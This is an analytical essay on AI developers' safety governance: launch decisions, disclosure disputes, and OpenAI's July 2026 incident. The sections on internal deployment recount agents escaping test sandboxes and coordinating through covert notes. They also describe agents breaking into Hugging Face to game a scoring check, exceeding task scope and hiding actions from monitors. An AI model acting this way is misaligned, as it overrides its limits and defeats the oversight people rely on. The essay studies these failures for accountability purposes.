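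Some safeguards only start to work after launch. In 2024 Anthropic described a plan with four layers: limits on who gets access, filters that act during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response when someone gets past the other three. Nobody can fully test the rapid response before the model has users. OpenAI likewise expects to deal with people using its models for political manipulation mainly through monitoring after release. A finding that a model is safe to launch is therefore partly a forecast of how well people will run these safeguards later.

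### Advice, decision and oversight

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of company staff, and the company's leadership can decline its advice. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, and that the group's leaders served one-year terms. The framework that OpenAI published the same day did not name the other members. Under the framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision.

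The board can reverse that decision, and its Safety and Security Committee may ask for information and review the leadership's decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since 2024, and Altman left it when Kolter took over. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said that the committee could halt a release even if the model would otherwise qualify. For Europe, the directors of a separate company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee how serious risks are handled.

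At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision together. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, gained some inspection powers in April 2026. It can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewer and must brief the trust regularly. These powers should help the trust find out about a bad decision, but they do not give it a general veto over releases.

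In both companies the board depends on the staff for information, so it may not hear about a disagreement among them before a launch. The officials who launched Challenger did not hear about the engineers' opposition. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety information was so divided within the company that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept those promises. One person's recollection is not enough to establish how common that was, but a committee that meets occasionally would presumably have even more trouble finding out than employees did.

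The clearest public example of a company deciding against a launch is OpenAI's announcement on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of a task and what the user had authorised. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain described a trade-off between laziness, where a model gives up too easily, and pushing through every obstacle, where it may do things nobody asked for. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but overstepped too often.

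An OpenAI vice-president, Tom Duff Gordon, gave British MPs a slightly different reason. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he said the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough in alignment. The two explanations overlap, but an AI agent can exceed its task even when the request is harmless and there is nothing to refuse, for example by rewriting ten files when a user asked it to correct one. Neither executive said who had made the decision, what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended, or which written standard the model had failed.

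Duff Gordon cited the decision to the MPs as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It is better evidence than a statement of good intentions, because a company gives something up when it withholds a finished product. It shows that OpenAI can call off a planned launch, whereas the fallback plan for GPT-4o allowed only for launching a different model on the same day.

But the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in the summer, and a few days before the announcement OpenAI had disclosed that its models had accessed two government websites. In terms of the agency condition, the likely penalty for a bad release had risen, because another incident would have been very damaging. The gain from a quick release was also smaller than usual, because the company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. Outsiders could have learned more about the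 process from this decision if OpenAI had made it when there were no recent incidents and a competitor was ahead.

### Publishing the results

In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to report on each model the framework covers, with details of the risk assessments in a system card or other document at launch. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, American developers had made only voluntary promises of this kind. Several companies told the White House in 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. In May 2024, a larger group, including Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul.

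Three releases in 2025 tested those promises.

| Model | Release | What the company published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | A short model card on 16 April and a fuller report in June | The first release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | No system card | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | A model card on 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

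Google said that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and would publish its documentation when the model became generally available. Fortune reported that Google had broken its promises to the White House and in Seoul by not publishing the report. Whether it did depends largely on whether an "experimental" model counts as a public release. Ordinary customers could use this one, so a promise that did not cover it would have been of little use to them. The label is like the cooker firm's exception for repaired units. It may be reasonable for a small trial, but it exempts more use from the promise as the trial grows.

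OpenAI's explanation for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report also depended on the meaning of "frontier". The company advertised the model as much better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions, but itself judged that the model was not at the frontier. If that was right, its promise did not apply. Obsolete noted that OpenAI had earlier released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, some weeks before publishing a safety report that described it as a frontier model. In May 2025 OpenAI opened a web page of safety test results that included GPT-4.1, which provided some of the missing information.

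The delay at xAI was harder to explain by how the model was defined, since the company presented Grok 4 as the best in the world. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly criticised the launch. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, answered that tests had taken place, but xAI did not publish the results until six weeks after the launch. The company had also missed its own May deadline for a final version of its safety framework, which it published on the same day as the Grok 4 model card.

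When a model launches without its report, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer ran the tests, even though people are already using the model. The delays at Google and xAI show that a launch could go ahead before the paperwork was ready, much as the cooker firm's software could print a shipping label without a safety approval. This looks like decoupling, though the dates alone do not show how either company organised the work. It is less plausible that a subunit acted alone, because Google and OpenAI publicly defended their omissions, which means their leaders at least tolerated them once the complaints began.

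SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but disputes have continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for "loss of control". OpenAI uses that phrase for the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model.

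The complaint has some basis in the text of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says in it that the company estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. It also describes most of its risk levels in this area as exploratory, so the dispute will probably be about how much detail the promise requires. The complaint is a watchdog's allegation, not a regulator's finding, and settling it would require comparing the company's published documents closely with the promise.

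### Changes after launch

A model can become more dangerous after release if the company trains it further or connects it to new tools. OpenAI says it may run lighter tests when it updates a model or has reason to think the risks have changed. For its most capable models under European law, it also decides every six months whether to update the original report. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable one within a month. Because OpenAI releases models frequently, the last exception could apply often.

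A company can also change how a model behaves by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question. This takes minutes and affects everyone who uses the product. If xAI's account of two such changes in 2025 is true, they are the closest cases here to a subordinate acting alone.

In February, users found an instruction for Grok 3 to ignore sources claiming that Musk or President Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineers, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said the change did not fit the company's values and that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

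On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's prompt without authority at about 3:15 that morning, bypassing the company's review of such changes and violating its internal policies. It did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have staff monitor for problems around the clock.

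If this is accurate, both changes were unauthorised, and the second broke a rule that was clearly in force. There is no independent evidence of what xAI's leaders wanted. Both changes suited opinions or interests that Musk had expressed in public, which made many people suspicious. But an employee might easily try to please the owner without an order from him, and nobody has produced such an order. xAI has not published the records of who changed the prompt and who approved the changes, which would probably settle the question.

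The company's own account also reflects rather poorly on its leaders. Users exposed the first change within a day or so, which should have shown the leaders how much damage one person could do by editing the prompt. Three months later, one person could still bypass the review in the middle of the night. Babuschkin's explanation in February had focused on the employee, who he said had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Tighter controls on changes to the prompt would have worked whether or not the next employee had absorbed that culture.

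Publishing the prompts did help outsiders in July, when Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. People could read a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. This time xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours, rather than an employee acting without permission.

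## Models in use inside the company before release

Users noticed the changes to Grok's prompt because Grok was a public product. When a company uses a model internally before release, outsiders usually learn of a problem only if it affects them.

Internal deployment is also harder to govern because it has no single date. A committee can meet before a launch, but a model comes into internal use gradually. One team tests an early version, another uses it for programming, and a third may use it to help train the next model. Each team starts its own runs, and these can need different tools and network access. Suppose a company starts 500 runs a week, and one in 1,000 has a mistake in the controls that isolate it. The chance of at least one faulty run in a week is

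1 − 0.999^500,

or about 39 per cent, and over ten weeks it is more than 99 per cent. A launch committee with the same error rate would probably never make a mistake, because it makes so few decisions.

Testing can itself be dangerous. To find out whether a model can break into computers, testers give it a computer, tools and plenty of time, and turn off the filters that would normally stop it. Similarly, the cooker firm's laboratory blocks a valve and heats a cooker until it bursts. No customer will own a cooker in that state, but a technician has to stand near it, and his safety depends on the screen around the test bench.

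More persistent models are harder to screen. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work towards a goal for a long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox, the sealed computing environment used for testing.

### The rules before the Hugging Face breach

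On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of what its staff did.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks written outside the company. In each task, an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps) must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's rules required each run to take place in a sandbox, separate from the internet and the company's other systems, though some runs could have limited access to web pages or software packages. Agents fetched the packages from Artifactory, an internal store, so they did not have to contact public stores.

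The sandboxes were less separate than they looked. Many runs shared this store and used the same login, so an agent in one sandbox could leave a file there for an agent in another.

OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' reasoning and actions. It focused them on its staff's use of coding agents and on the training runs it considered riskiest. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitors did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It estimates that its new monitoring system adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

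It is less clear who was responsible for stopping a test. Employees told the New York Times, in an article DT Next carried, that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. On-call staff handled alerts. OpenAI's governance framework had sections on triaging safety incidents and allocating responsibility, but after the breach the company was still planning to specify which teams must respond when a model misbehaves and who may pause its work. The staff on duty in June may therefore have had no clear rule to follow.

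### What staff saw and when leaders knew

OpenAI's report gives this sequence for 2026.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory during training | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this date, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
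| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaws they knew about |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Cyber tests had resumed on 7 July |
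| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and then to discover the link with Hugging Face |

The decision of 27 June looks like the best chance that OpenAI missed. One team had seen the message board a month earlier, and the responders had now found it again, along with signs that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board. Stuckey later wrote, in a post quoted by WIRED, "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". When WIRED asked why the staff who knew had not told him, a spokesperson repeated that, with hindsight, OpenAI could have responded earlier.

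The security leaders therefore still did not know about the board nearly six weeks after a team first saw it. Williamson's formula describes orders going down a hierarchy, but warnings can also get lost on the way up. If three people in a chain each have a 50% chance of passing on an odd finding, it reaches the top one time in eight.

Normalisation of deviance is another possible explanation. OpenAI calls cheating by models a long-standing problem in training and testing, so staff may have seen the message board as just another example. But the company has not published what the on-call staff were thinking, and a tired person could make the same decision even if standards had not slipped.

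OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack only after Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, after finding Hugging Face logins among files that its agents had stored, OpenAI asked the company to cancel the logins. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so while dealing with the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

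### What the agents did

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

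The instructions allowed an agent to use only the specified flaw, but many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers that the test would accept. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained an answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers without the attack.

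The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined in because they expected it to help the other agents cheat.

OpenAI found that its training had encouraged this sort of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing how it responded. Instead, the agent gained access to where the program was stored, copied it, and received a reward for a correct answer. Wells Fargo's sales targets had similarly rewarded cheating.

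This is strong evidence that the agents exceeded their instructions, but much weaker evidence of how the staff behaved. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators examined and could redact what they published. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response from the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, which led to some errors. The main evidence on employees' conduct is OpenAI's own report and what a few employees have told journalists.

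### Did the staff depart from policy?

An AI agent's misbehaviour is not in itself a breach of company policy by staff. An agent can exceed its instructions while everyone in the company follows the rules, and staff can break the rules even when the agent behaves well. Similarly, if a cooker bursts during a laboratory test, the burst is not itself a breach of the firm's policy, but the technicians have committed one if they tested the cooker without the required screen or carried on after the rules required them to stop.

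The published evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff mostly followed the isolation rule. They ran the tests in sandboxes, and the agents got out through flaws in Artifactory that its maker did not yet know about. The shared login was part of the design. The failure looks more like the result of a poor policy than of staff departing from it.

It is harder to say whether the decision to let the run continue in June departed from policy. OpenAI's report mentions no rule that required on-call staff to stop the run, and the company only later began to write down which kinds of behaviour must go to more senior people. If there was no such rule, the staff used their discretion badly but did not depart from policy. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May would have departed from policy if it had a duty to report the access and failed to do so, but OpenAI mentions no such duty either. There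 is a separate dispute about whether the breach also showed that a model had crossed the Critical threshold.

### The employees' warnings

The New York Times account suggests that some of OpenAI's leaders knew about the gap in monitoring. According to the version in DT Next, two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

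Two employees also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers had dismissed the concerns or acted on them too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, responded that the company was committed to safety, took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its development.

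The Times saw the messages, so this is better evidence than recollection alone. But it did not name the employees or executives, and readers cannot see the full exchange. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. In the printed answer, Pusateri does not deny that the exchange took place.

This account is compatible with Stuckey's statement that he did not know about the message board, since an executive can know that some tests are unmonitored without knowing what is happening in them. But the account makes ignorance a weaker excuse. The Challenger commission's phrase "known (or should have known)" would fit a leader who had received such a warning and rejected monitoring that might have revealed the problem. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

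If the account is right, employees reported a problem to people with the authority to fix it, who put the release date first. Those people may have broken no rule, because nothing in OpenAI's description of its earlier monitoring suggests it was compulsory for every test. As with the computing power for the superalignment team, the leaders decided how much weight to give a safety aim that competed with products.

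### Other developers and late disclosures

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. The Decoder reports that METR had by then counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

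On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One of them, Mythos 5, made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The misconfiguration is more directly attributable to people than the flaws in Artifactory are, because someone set up those tests differently from how Anthropic intended. If Anthropic's rules required isolation, running the tests without it was a deviation, even if everyone involved believed the isolation was in place. It is less certain that the agents overreached, since an agent with permission to attack a practice target may not be able to tell that a faulty setup has connected it to a real one. This may be the reverse of the OpenAI case, in which the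 agents' overreach is well established and the staff's departure from policy is doubtful.

Tests from outside suppliers can add to the difficulty. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so OpenAI was using a test with many tasks that no agent could pass honestly. A developer cannot control how outsiders write tests, but it can check the tests and decide whether to use them.

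Companies have also been slow to tell people about these incidents. Earlier in 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks. OpenAI was much quicker after the break-in at Hugging Face. It informed Hugging Face on the day it found the link and made a public statement the next day. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI had less to gain from silence.

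Whatever the agents had done, people decided to delay disclosing the takeover of the wiki. OpenAI's governance framework has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders, so whether the company broke its policy probably depends on whether the takeover was serious enough to count as one. By 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of those organisations had presumably not made announcements that would have forced the company to disclose the activity.

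### The pauses from July to September 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work after the breach, and news reports have sometimes failed to distinguish between them. Three of the entries below mention reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

| When OpenAI stopped | What it stopped | How the pause ended |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet | Gradually, as each piece of work met new security rules. Many were still waiting on 18 August |
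| 25 July | All training and use of the research model behind the attack, and of models derived from it | OpenAI locked the research model away |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI carried out smaller training runs and tests |
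| 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | On 1 October, after 11 days |

Anthropic stopped less of its work. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

The September pause at OpenAI shows that the repairs made over the summer were not enough. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to DT Next, a review also found other unauthorised access that had gone unnoticed. Before resuming training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that the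 company fixed the flaws they had used.

OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the agents in July were very persistent. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research also reported a weakness, found in a pilot review earlier in the year, that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws the two organisations found in its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

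The pauses slowed OpenAI down, and the company says that the security work caused great expense and delay. The pauses are therefore some evidence that its leaders had changed their priorities since the exchange that the two employees described. But almost everything outsiders know about what stopped, and when it restarted, comes from OpenAI.

The change most relevant to the events of June is a new rule about alerts. When the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, before this rule, the run continued because nobody decided to stop it, much as the Atlas at Vandenberg flew because nobody cancelled the launch.

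The rule on pausing tests after 30 minutes could make a large difference. On 19 July the first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. By 14:43 the agents had used stolen logins to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. A pause 30 minutes after the first alert would have come about two hours before that. But the rule applies only to the most serious alerts, and the first sign on 19 July was unusual activity by a few internal accounts, which might not have qualified. The rule also depends on someone answering the page and being willing to halt a colleague's work, so OpenAI is building a system to stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

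## Disputed wording and changed rules

OpenAI's new rule about alerts applies to likely breaches of a "critical security boundary", so somebody has to decide which boundaries are critical. Most safety rules contain a word or two that require similar judgment. If the people bound by a rule also interpret it, they can follow their own reading and still do what the rule was meant to prevent.

### How interpretation narrows a rule

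The political scientist Michael Lipsky described this power in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, which is about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Their rules are often vague and they have too many cases for the time they have, so they develop their own ways of deciding who gets what. Lipsky argued that these decisions, added together, are the policy that people actually receive. Suppose a law promises help to families in "urgent need", and an overworked clerk counts only those who face eviction this week. The law then helps fewer families in her town, even though she has not defied anyone.

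At AI developers, the people who interpret policy are often near the top, unlike the officials Lipsky describes, who work at the bottom of large organisations. OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group the final say when it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model, and Anthropic leaves such questions to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The leadership may therefore be responsible for a convenient reading of the policy.

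Suppose the cooker firm's rule is that no new model may go on general sale before a full review. A retailer wants 500 cookers by Friday, and one test is still unfinished. The warehouse manager can ask whether a cooker with a different handle is a "new" model, whether one retailer counts as "general sale", and whether a review with one test missing is "full" enough. The rule stops him only if he gives the strict answer every time. If he does so four times out of five, the rule stops him in

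0.8³,

or about 51 per cent of cases. He may not be acting in bad faith. Once he has found a reading that lets him ship, he has little reason to keep looking for one that doesn't.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's 2026 policy, has described this temptation. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher, quotes him as writing that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which made two of the complaints below.

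Even when a policy sets an exact numerical limit, there can be disputes about what the limit covers. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

A company that finds the wording of its own rule inconvenient can amend the rule or explain what the wording always meant. Unlike an amendment, an explanation also applies to past conduct, so it can make an apparent breach count as compliance.

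### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. It was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework's list of requirements for that rating includes safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no further condition.

But in the next column of the same table, which describes the risks that the safeguards address, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. This is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. On OpenAI's reading, that condition also applies to the requirement, so a High model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy.

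OpenAI set out this reading in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch. It said it had recently realised that its wording was ambiguous. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked a model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the High rating alone triggered the requirement, and staff were using the model on a large scale, OpenAI had by its own description failed to meet it.

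OpenAI's reading has some support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had described this part of the text as confusing ten months earlier, when no decision depended on it. The framework also has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, which suggests that a model with this ability should need a report on misalignment safeguards if it is rated High in any category. That entry might seem redundant if a High cyber rating already required those safeguards, but it would still matter for biology and AI self-improvement, where the requirements for a High rating do not mention misalignment.

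Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The framework also allows a developer to show that a model is safe by showing that it cannot act autonomously. Under its narrow reading, OpenAI did not have to write a safeguards report, but it could have accepted that the requirement applied and made this argument in one, with evidence.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It had no definitive proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI had found no such autonomy using substitute tests and the judgement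 of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own. If OpenAI had applied its "cannot rule out" standard to autonomy, even its own reading of the policy might have required the safeguards.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI had promised to clarify what it meant in a later version of the framework, but in August it was still planning a revision. By then its agents had spent days attacking Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

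The text is too unclear to prove that the launch deviated from it. OpenAI's uneven standard of proof is more troubling than the unclear wording, because a company can apply such a standard however clearly it words the rule.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of increasing ability for all of them except manipulation.

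The Midas Project's September complaint about missing risk assessments also concerns these tiers. OpenAI had not published them for any major model since May. Forlini lists a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards have no sections for the four kinds of risk and do not mention tiers.

The dispute is about whether OpenAI promised to publish the risk tiers. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it promised to publish "details of these assessments". The Midas Project holds that a report without the tier leaves out the result of the assessment. On a narrower reading, OpenAI can decide that a tier is not practicable, or publish other details instead.

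OpenAI told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, which is a partial answer. The upper two cyber tiers are worded almost exactly like the older framework's High and Critical levels, so anyone who knows OpenAI rated Astra Critical can infer that it belongs in Tier 3. The same is true of biological weapons.

A reader cannot do this for most of the loss-of-control tiers. Tier 2 describes a model that can do an expert's sustained work and reliably evade detection, even when monitors read its reasoning. After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders would have especially wanted to know whether Astra could do that. OpenAI's best defence is that these tiers are exploratory, but it says it already estimates the risk, so it should have had something to publish.

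With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was interpreting an almost ten-month-old text. In this case, it released the first model without tiers about a month after publishing the framework. If it had already found the tiers unworkable, it could have said so in a sentence of the system card.

### Early access to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive work. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model affected its latest Risk Report in two situations:

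- when it "publicly deployed" a significantly more capable model
- within 30 days of deploying a model internally, if it determined that the model posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic published the discussion on the day of the announcement, 42 days after its staff began using the model on 24 February. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a small set of outside customers had also received it through a limited research programme. Some seem to have had it for weeks.

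Anthropic had not defined "public deployment". If the phrase covers any access from outside the company, the discussion was due when the first customers received the model, so it was late. If it covers only access for the general public, Anthropic owed no discussion in April. Access may have become public on 7 April, when Anthropic announced a larger group of users, but it is hard to find a principle that counts the larger group as public but not the smaller one.

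Anthropic uses the word "release" inconsistently. Its *System Card* (2026) describes the decision "to release the model to a small number of partners", but a footnote two pages later states that "the model has not been released". Anthropic also cited the duty to publish a discussion when it provided one, which suggests that it thought the duty applied. But it may have drafted that passage when it still expected a general release.

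"Public" more naturally means the general public, but on that reading a model in use at dozens of large companies would count as neither publicly nor internally deployed, which Anthropic probably did not intend.

The 30-day deadline depends on two other words, "significant" and "determined". Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which could be a significant addition to the risk from its public models or too small to count as one. Anthropic had also set no date by which it must determine this. The 30 days ended in late March if they run from first use, but if they run from the determination, Anthropic was on time so long as it decided on or after 8 March. A company could indefinitely postpone a deadline that runs from the determination by not reaching a conclusion.

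The word "significant" was also a problem in the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which a model crosses if it significantly helps certain dangerous groups make them. Anthropic admitted that on a "very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already crossed the threshold, because they make people generally more productive. It set that reading aside, asked instead whether the model was comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and concluded that the model was not. Anthropic said it would probably revise the policy to match its intentions.

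This resembles what OpenAI had done two months earlier. Both companies chose the less demanding reading at about the time the choice mattered. Anthropic's reason is better, though, because a threshold that many ordinary models had already crossed could not be used to identify the unusually dangerous ones. Anthropic also published the reading that counted against it, so that others could disagree.

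At worst, Anthropic was some weeks late with a document. For the first time, it had held a 24-hour review of a model's alignment before staff could use the model widely. The lapse matters mainly as a sign of how the company might handle a harder question under the same time pressure.

### Whether OpenAI's models were Critical in July

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. It can also reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

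Two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, several experts argued that the models involved had reached the Critical level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Johnston pointed out that the models had worked on their own over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

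Johnston also recognized that OpenAI could disagree. The flaws that the agents used may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Two companies' systems also may not count as "many" critical ones. The second route raises fewer such problems, but OpenAI never defined what counts as a well-defended target or a new kind of attack. Nobody had given the agents even a general goal of attacking Hugging Face. They chose that goal themselves, which seems worse than what the definition describes but does not quite match it.

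OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said a review was under way and that the company would publish a technical report. On 25 July, the day her article appeared, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had carried out most of the attack. This was roughly what a Critical rating would have required for that model, but OpenAI did not say whether the rating applied.

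On 7 August OpenAI determined that a different model, Astra, might have Critical abilities. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and on 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some training. In September it rated Astra Critical. That rating does not show that the critics were right about the July models, because OpenAI described Astra and the attack as separate developments.

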